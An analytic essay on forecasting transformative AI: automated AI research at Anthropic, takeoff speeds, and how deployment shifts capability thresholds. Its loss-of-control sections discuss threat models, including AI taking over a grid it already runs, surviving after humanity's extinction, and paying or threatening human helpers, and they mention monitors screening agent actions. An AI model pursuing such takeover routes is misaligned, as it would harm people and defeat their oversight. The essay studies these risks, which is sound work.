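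Forethought suspects that the first big change will be in how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. If AGI arrived after such a change, people would already understand their situation much better than anyone does today or, if things had gone badly, their AI assistants would have been misleading them for years.

A billion weekly users is good evidence that AI spreads quickly but weaker evidence that it changes much, because few large companies had built it deeply into their work by 2025. Forethought also published in December 2025, and the best evidence for rapid AGI has come from Anthropic since then.

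### How much AI research AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on its own use of AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's own models rated the research and development work, and by their estimate Claude led 26% of it in August, up from 1% in March. The rating scale comes from Epoch AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Claude also collaborated on more than 90% of the research work but did none of it fully autonomously.

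Anthropic's models were therefore rating how much Anthropic's models do, and distinguishing leading from collaborating takes a lot of judgment. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations about as much access as its internal risk teams have, and these evaluators could check the ratings.

The 26% share is a poor measure of speed. By Amdahl's law, if that work took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributes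 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But the speedup estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the researchers analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when they include other companies' models. Most of the tasks also had clear answers, unlike much real research. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

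Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the doubling to what AI must be doing for researchers. Effective compute grows through better algorithms and through larger training runs. If the two normally contribute equally and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labor and chips for experiments matter equally, so

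speed of algorithmic progress = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

and tripling the speed takes nine times the labor. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's figures, she gets a range of about 4x to 9x. She then raises her guess to around 10x, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x.

Claude could lead only 26% of the work and still produce a tenfold speedup if it also made the other 74% go about seven times as fast (0.74 / 0.1 = 7.4). Most of the gain would then come from work that people still lead. Cotra still warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would leave the rest of the world very little time to adapt, much as people who expect rapid AGI assume.

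### What AI companies need from other people

AI companies, like other firms, have to reorganize to make good use of AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, reviewing it became the bottleneck. Anthropic described this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law. By August the company had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform, and a system screened every action before an agent carried it out. A rival that obtained the same model without the platform, the screening or the review habits would get less research out of it.

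Even if a company never releases its models, the capability needed to speed up research depends on what the company did with its earlier models. But it could learn the same lessons by using AI only on its own research, so this doesn't show that outside deployment matters. Customers probably help by finding failures that staff would miss, but nobody has measured how much.

Money is a stronger link to the outside. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 so far. A full year at that last rate would make the increase 120-fold in three years. More revenue buys more chips. In Cotra's formula, more chips for experiments mean that a weaker AI is enough to reach the same research speed:

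| Computing power for experiments, compared with the old trend | Labor speedup needed to triple the speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| The same | 9x |
| 2x | 4.5x |
| 3x | 3x |

If customers paid for three times the chips, an AI that made researchers three times as productive would achieve as much as one that made them nine times as productive without the extra chips. By this measure, the threshold for automating research is lower in a world where customers bought a lot of weak AI.

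The size of the effect depends on how much of the money would have come anyway. Investors often pay for chips years before customers do, and Google can pay from advertising. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's recent speedup. But investors expect revenue, and they would surely have paid less if there had been no customers. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) notes that GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year before ChatGPT. It suggests coding agents may have reached a similar turning point in late 2025, which would make the current surge temporary.

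Companies also need other people's permission. Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier AI development. If earlier AI had alarmed governments enough to create one, a company might have a sufficiently capable automated researcher but not be allowed to run it. The AI Futures Project excludes such reactions from its forecast dates by assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress.

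Finally, an AI that excels at AI research may need data from other fields before it can do everyone else's work, as Tadepalli argues. Companies in those fields produce some of that data when they use weaker models. How much this deployment matters depends on how quickly a strong AI could learn a field without that data.

### Christiano's argument that weaker AI comes first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a general reason to doubt the silent route. It argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds AGI. That AI would make the economy grow almost as fast as AGI would and give its owners almost as much military power, so the world will have changed radically by the time AGI arrives.

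Christiano called this a slow takeoff. He made it precise by predicting that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The name is a little misleading, because doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, and he expected AI to change the world sooner than it would in a fast takeoff.

Critics pointed to human evolution, since our brains are only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees have built nothing close to a city. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, whereas developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can. That seems right about AI in general, since companies sell each generation of models for whatever it can do.

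It is more doubtful that a slightly less capable AI would have almost as large an effect when AI does most of a job and people do the rest. An AI that can do 90% of research tasks speeds up research at most tenfold, and one that can do 99% speeds it up at most 100-fold. The second AI may be only slightly more capable, but its effect could be ten times as large. Even so, a laboratory working ten times faster would be a major change, so this objection weakens Christiano's conclusion without overturning it.

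Time is the larger difficulty. A slightly worse AI changes the world only if people outside the company get to use it before its successor replaces it. If progress doubles in speed, a capability gain that used to take a year takes six months. If a company also keeps each new model to itself for some months, customers might always be a generation or two behind, and hospitals and governments would have little time to make use of each model. Christiano's argument would then be right about what companies can build but wrong about how much AI the rest of the world has put to use. The evidence so far is mixed, since companies are buying weaker AI at a rapidly growing rate but the world economy is growing far more slowly than 19%.

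### When people could lose control

Even if a few companies automate AI research quietly, the resulting system's potential effect on everyone else depends on conditions outside those companies. These conditions matter most for the relative threshold at which people could lose control of AI.

Deployment can move this threshold in either direction. Suppose the operator of an electricity grid uses AI to find and repair flaws in its software, so that a hostile AI has to be more capable to break in. The operator then lets an AI balance supply and demand, and after ten years nobody on the night shift has ever done it by hand. An AI that already runs the grid doesn't have to break in, and the operator can't switch it off without risking a blackout. The handover therefore lowers the capability needed to seize the grid, perhaps by more than the repairs raised it.

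Competent rival AI also raises the threshold, as long as it doesn't side with the hostile AI. Copies of one model, or similarly trained models, might share faults and goals, in which case deploying more of them would lower the threshold.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives the most developed account of how people could lose control by handing things over to AI. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create, and that this need weakens as AI takes over these roles. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is true of some governments funded by oil revenue. The losses also reinforce each other, because economic power brings political influence, which can be used to change economic rules. All this could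 happen without any single AI plotting a takeover or any sudden jump in capability.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a pure form of path dependence. Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, people could keep handing over decisions, infrastructure and skills to it for another 20 years. T(w), the capability needed for people to lose control, would then keep falling until existing systems were enough. A forecast based only on capability would miss this loss of control.

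People might notice that they are handing decisions to AI and stop. They would still own companies and vote, and Forethought lists stronger democracy, through wider participation and better oversight, as a possible benefit of AI. But they would be under pressure to continue, because a firm or army that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Whether voters could hold back every competitor at once is an open political question, and the answer depends only partly on how capable AI is.

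The silent route leaves people with their skills and jobs but few defenses. Forethought thinks it "unusually perilous", because people would face superintelligent AI without the tools for coordination and automated safety work that earlier changes might have supplied. It therefore suggests speeding up those technologies relative to others, which amounts to deliberately raising the control threshold. The company's own precautions would also matter most on this route. Reuters reports that in August Anthropic screened more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. In a sample week in July, safety work got about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and 12% of the part used for research by AI itself. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because, when work benefits safety and capability equally, it counts that work as capability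 work.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. The path to transformative AI through automated research may therefore have opened before anyone outside AI companies had prepared for it.

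### AI that could survive without people

An AI that wiped out humanity would have to keep its own power stations running afterward. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra, who now works at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars, debate when AI could do this. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if, after every human died, it could maintain its factories, mines, power plants and robots and keep growing its own population. She thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

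Cotra and Lee disagree more about robot bodies than about how intelligent AI will become. Cotra notes that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and she suspects that poor "brains" limit these robots more than hardware does. Lee thinks human hands are far ahead of anything on sale, and that a robot that goes back to the factory every week isn't worth having. Six years ago he visited Starship, which makes sidewalk delivery robots, and wrote that its robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

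Part of the gap comes from the number of robots each has in mind: Cotra speaks of millions and Lee of 100 million to a billion. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double production every year, they will have made about ten million after ten years but will not reach the bottom of Lee's range until the fourteenth, even if no robots wear out. The starting point matters just as much. If an earlier generation of AI had already created a market for a million robots a year, factories would make the ten millionth in the fourth year. An equally capable AI would therefore become self-sufficient much sooner in a world that had already automated much of its physical production.

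People can also redesign equipment to suit robots. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if the world's equipment had, say, bigger knobs. Each such redesign lowers the dexterity an AI needs to do without people.

Deployment can also give later AI knowledge that was never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone who worked in the world's chip factories vanished and only the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the factories could take decades, because thousands of specialists have never recorded the settings that keep particular machines working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because demand for chips makes it profitable. A later AI would then get the knowledge from a commercial product. Otherwise, it would have to be capable enough to work everything out by trial and error, which Cotra thinks future systems may manage.

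An AI may also not need full self-sufficiency. Cotra guesses that it would take tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. If automation cut that to thousands, an AI would need only that many helpers, whom it could pay or threaten. Lee doubts the number will fall that low, because even if robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there for the rest, and the world has a great many mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces. But he expects that well before full self-sufficiency, an AI could run a society of willing people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions.

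This history would be irrelevant if a superintelligent AI could direct laboratory work that produces tiny, semi-biological machines able to copy themselves, because it could then do without the robots, the mines and the missing specialists. Cotra says this is hard to rule out, while Lee thinks it might take a different kind of technology and decades of work. They disagree about how much a very intelligent system can do in a world that isn't ready for it, which is also what divides believers in the silent route from everyone else.

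For the slower route, Cotra wants someone to map every step of AI production, from the mine to the data center, and count the people each step still needs. Repeating the count every year would show how far deployment outside the AI companies was lowering this threshold.

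## How much a moving threshold changes a forecast

The yearly count that Cotra wants would show how fast deployment was lowering the threshold for self-sufficient AI. A forecaster would still have to work out how much sooner AI would reach it. The difference could be a few months or a few decades, depending mainly on how fast AI is improving.

### Arrival time when the requirement moves

Measure capability as effective compute and count it in powers of ten. Let G be the gap between today's best AI and the requirement, g the amount AI gains each year, and d the amount by which the requirement rises each year. If the requirement is falling, d is negative. After t years AI has gained g × t, while the distance it has to cover has become G + d × t. AI reaches the requirement when the two are equal, so

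t = G / (g − d)

When d is zero, this is the ordinary forecast for a fixed requirement. Suppose G is 3, meaning that AI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute.

| Growth in effective compute | Falling requirement (d = −0.2) | Fixed requirement (d = 0) | Rising requirement (d = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year (g = 1) | 2.5 years | 3 years | 3.75 years |
| Twofold a year (g = 0.3) | 6 years | 10 years | 30 years |

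These numbers illustrate the formula and are not estimates. A d of 0.2 means the requirement rises 58% a year, but nobody has measured whether it rises at all. If d reached g, AI would never meet the requirement.

With tenfold annual growth, close to the recent rate of 10.7-fold in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, a rising requirement delays the date by nine months. With twofold growth, the same rise delays it by 20 years. A rise also adds more time than an equal fall removes, so a forecaster who doesn't know the sign of d can't assume that the two possibilities cancel. With twofold growth, the wait is 6 years if the requirement falls and 30 if it rises, an average of 18, compared with 10 for a fixed requirement.

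The date depends only on the difference between g and d, so an error of 0.2 in g matters as much as a drift of 0.2. The bigger worry is g only if forecasters are more likely to be badly wrong about it, and so far they have been. The growth that Cotra and Davidson expected works out to a g of 0.56, but the actual g was 1.03. The error of 0.47 is more than twice the drift in the table.

In a slowdown the drift probably matters more. Errors about growth tend to shrink in proportion to growth, but the drift may not, because firms and regulators could go on adapting to existing AI for years after it stopped improving quickly. Suppose a forecaster might be wrong about g by 30% in either direction. With tenfold growth, the date then ranges from 2.3 to 4.3 years away, which is wider than the range from the drift. With twofold growth it ranges from 7.7 to 14.3 years, while the drift gives a range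 of 6 to 30. If AI stopped improving altogether while the requirement kept falling by 0.2 a year, existing systems would meet it after 15 years. Kulveit and colleagues imagine such a case, in which people hand control to AI that no longer improves.

Growth could slow that much. METR's Thomas Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that growth then slows, reaching 1.25-fold a year in 2058. If algorithms also stopped improving, 1.25-fold growth would mean a g of 0.1, and even a small drift could decide whether AI ever reached the threshold. Kwa thinks any reasonable model predicts superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down, the two cases in which drift matters most.

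### The same comparison for coding

The AI Futures Project's uplift method allows a similar comparison with numbers that forecasters use. Kokotajlo's simple version requires an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. The figure is 32x in the full model, though the AI Futures Project expects the true figure to be a little lower. Each row in the table below changes one input and keeps the others at Kokotajlo's values of 20x, five months and 2x.

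| Input | Values | Months until Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift required | 10x, 20x, 32x | 16, 21, 25 |
| Months for (uplift − 1) to double | 2, 3.5, 5 | 8, 15, 21 |
| Uplift today | 4x, 2x, 1.04x | 13, 21, 44 |

More than tripling the requirement delays the date by nine months. The values in the other two rows also have some support. Anthropic's staff surveys imply a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo uses five months because researchers he respects sense slower growth. The 4x figure is the average from Anthropic's April survey, and 1.04x is about the lowest figure he thinks is consistent with METR's trial. Disagreement about how much AI helps programmers today moves the date by up to 31 months.

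This model can also include drift, with doublings in place of powers of ten. Going from 2x to 20x requires 4.25 doublings of (uplift − 1), which takes 21 months at 2.4 doublings a year. If the required (uplift − 1) itself doubled every 20 months, d would be 0.6 a year and an Automated Coder would arrive after 28 months. The requirement would have risen to about 52x by then, but the delay would be only seven months.

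For forecasts based on time horizons, the trend outweighs the threshold even more. Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one, which removed about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his doubling time of four months. In Kwa's test of the same model, changing how quickly the doublings speed up moved the date from 2028 to 2049. If doublings speed up, AI meets any finite requirement by a definite date, however fast the requirement rises. A rising requirement can cause a long delay only if doublings stay steady or slow down.

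Kwa's own model shows a milder version of this pattern. His forecast date depended most on how quickly extra compute turns into automation and how quickly further software improvements become harder. It depended much less on the share of AI research that AI could already do in January 2026, which he put between 25% and 50%. Under his assumptions, an AI that starts at 25% needs between 5 and 100 times as much effective compute to reach 50%. This makes the distance to the target very uncertain, but the effect on the date is smaller because AI covers that distance quickly.

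### Why forecasters have changed their dates since 2025

Forecasters usually explain their revisions, so their explanations show which part of the formula they thought they had got wrong.

| Date | Milestone and forecaster | Revision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Full automation of AI research by 2029 (Greenblatt) | From a 25% chance to 15% | New evidence |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder (Lifland) | About five years later | Changed model |
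| April 2026 | Automated Coder (Kokotajlo) | From late 2029 to mid-2028 | New evidence and a lower requirement |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | Slightly earlier | New evidence and methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (Kokotajlo) | From even odds before 2029 to probably 2027 | New evidence |

Greenblatt had thought 2025 might bring a jump in what AI could do. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reports that there was no jump, though time horizons were doubling every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024. He also lists his two largest disagreements with Kokotajlo, which were about g and G. Kokotajlo gave a 35% chance that doublings would soon come twice as fast as Greenblatt expected, while Greenblatt gave 10 to 15%. Greenblatt also thought the gap between AI that reliably does month-long tasks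 and AI that automates research engineering was larger than Kokotajlo did, probably about two years.

The December revision came mostly from rethinking. The AI Futures Project compared its old and new models on the same milestone, the superhuman coder, and divided the five-year difference into parts:

- about two years because AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding
- about one year because experiments need computing power
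- about one year because the company's chips and staff will grow more slowly than the forecasters had assumed
- about one year from updated parameters, of which 0.6 years came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected

Only the 0.6 years is clearly a response to new data. Part of the first item came from a bug, and part came from the old model's assumption that software improvements never get harder to find.

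By April, progress had been faster than expected. The AI Futures Project gave Kokotajlo's lower requirement as one of four reasons for moving his date about 18 months earlier. By the calculation above, it accounts for at most six of those months. Most of the rest came from newly tested models and a faster estimated trend. That evidence was noisy, though. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she guessed in January that the best model's time horizon would rise from five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. That interval includes both almost no progress and a result already above her year-end forecast.

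In November the forecasters revised both G and g. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that AI is closer to fully automating AI research than he had thought and is getting there faster. He changed his mind less about whether progress would keep accelerating afterward, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might still limit the speedup to several times today's pace.

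Tadepalli thinks people revised too much, since extra chips for experiments could explain a good part of Anthropic's speedup. Under a model by Greenblatt, if the company had doubled its experimental computing power relative to the old trend, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's survey of its own researchers, in which the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the newest AI instead of an older model. He calculates that this means researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, far below the 7x he had earlier used to explain the speedup. If he is right, g is high now but AI is doing less to raise it further. METR warned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

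Some apparent revisions come from a change of milestone. The April 2025 scenario used the superhuman coder, which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defined as AI that works 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI Futures Project later switched to the Automated Coder, which is somewhat easier to reach, and in November it put most of its effort into the Superhuman AI Researcher. Comparing the headline dates without accounting for these changes would misstate how much the forecasters had changed their minds. To avoid this problem, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, measured how fast events were progressing relative to the original scenario. They got about 65% of the predicted pace in February, and a later update raised this to 75%.

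It can also be unclear whether AI has reached a milestone. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra says a wave of new theorems had seemed to plainly disprove her prediction that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but the prediction was harder to score than she expected. Some forecasts change without much outside cause. One forecaster, commenting on the AI Futures Project's April update, said his view had moved mostly because he had thought about it more carefully.

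None of these forecasters gives as a main reason that deployed AI had changed what the milestone requires. This is weak evidence against drift, because forecasters whose models have no d must attribute their errors to something else. But other evidence also suggests that the trend has been the main source of disagreement and error. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to expect faster gains on benchmarks. But someone could expect fast gains and still give a late date if they thought the requirement was rising,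 and Epoch AI points out that long timelines needn't come from expecting slow benchmark progress.

The closest thing to a measured drift is in Naam's critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares the time horizons implied by METR's trend with those OpenAI and Google report for real work inside their companies. At 80% success, the implied horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant factor of 33 would be about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, and would only make G larger. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so a forecaster who extrapolates the benchmark would have to add a positive d. This drift would occur even if nobody outside the companies used AI, because it comes from the benchmark becoming a worse guide to real work. The problem may get worse, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026),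 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

### Adding drift to a model

No published forecasting model appears to include a requirement that moves with deployment. Cotra, Davidson, Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and Kwa all hold the requirement constant within a given run, except that Davidson allows for giving a weaker AI more time to think. Several of them make research harder as it advances, but this lowers g and leaves the requirement unchanged.

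Adding drift would take one more parameter. Let u be the share of the economy's work in which people use AI, and let k be the number of powers of ten by which the requirement differs between a world that uses AI everywhere and one that uses it nowhere. Then

d = k × (yearly change in u)

The value of k is negative if weak AI prepares the world for strong AI, and positive if it creates new tasks and rules that keep people involved. Suppose k is 2 and deployment, u, starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points a year, so d is again 0.2. With tenfold annual growth in effective compute, AI still meets the requirement after 3.75 years, when u is just under 48%. With twofold growth, deployment is complete after nine years, by which time the requirement has risen by 1.8 powers of ten. AI then has to cover 4.8 powers of ten from its starting point, which takes 16 years, compared with 30 under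 the constant drift in the earlier table.

If deployment causes the threshold to drift, the drift stops once deployment is complete, so AI eventually catches up unless deployment keeps creating new obstacles forever. The delay is at most k × (1 − u) / g, using today's value of u. If k is 1 and u is 10%, that is about 11 months with tenfold annual growth and three years with twofold annual growth.

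Trends in uplift and revenue already include some of the preparation that a negative k describes, so adding the new term to forecasts based on those trends would count some of that preparation twice. The term belongs in models that measure capability directly, through effective compute or benchmarks.

Deployment also adds to g, because revenue from customers pays for chips. If deployment adds equally to g and d, the forecast date stays the same. *GATE* already includes the effect on g, but Kwa notes that neither his model nor the AI Futures Project's includes feedback from the wider economy to AI progress.

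For now, forecasters adjust by hand for factors their models leave out. In December 2025 Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. In August 2026 his colleague Brendan Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Either of them could have adjusted for drift in the same way, but without an estimate of k they would have been guessing. The startup trial, which gave the same models to firms that organize their work differently, shows how one might begin to estimate k. The estimate would be of little use to someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, because deployment would have so little time to change the threshold before then. It would be much more useful to someone who expects a pause or a long slowdown.
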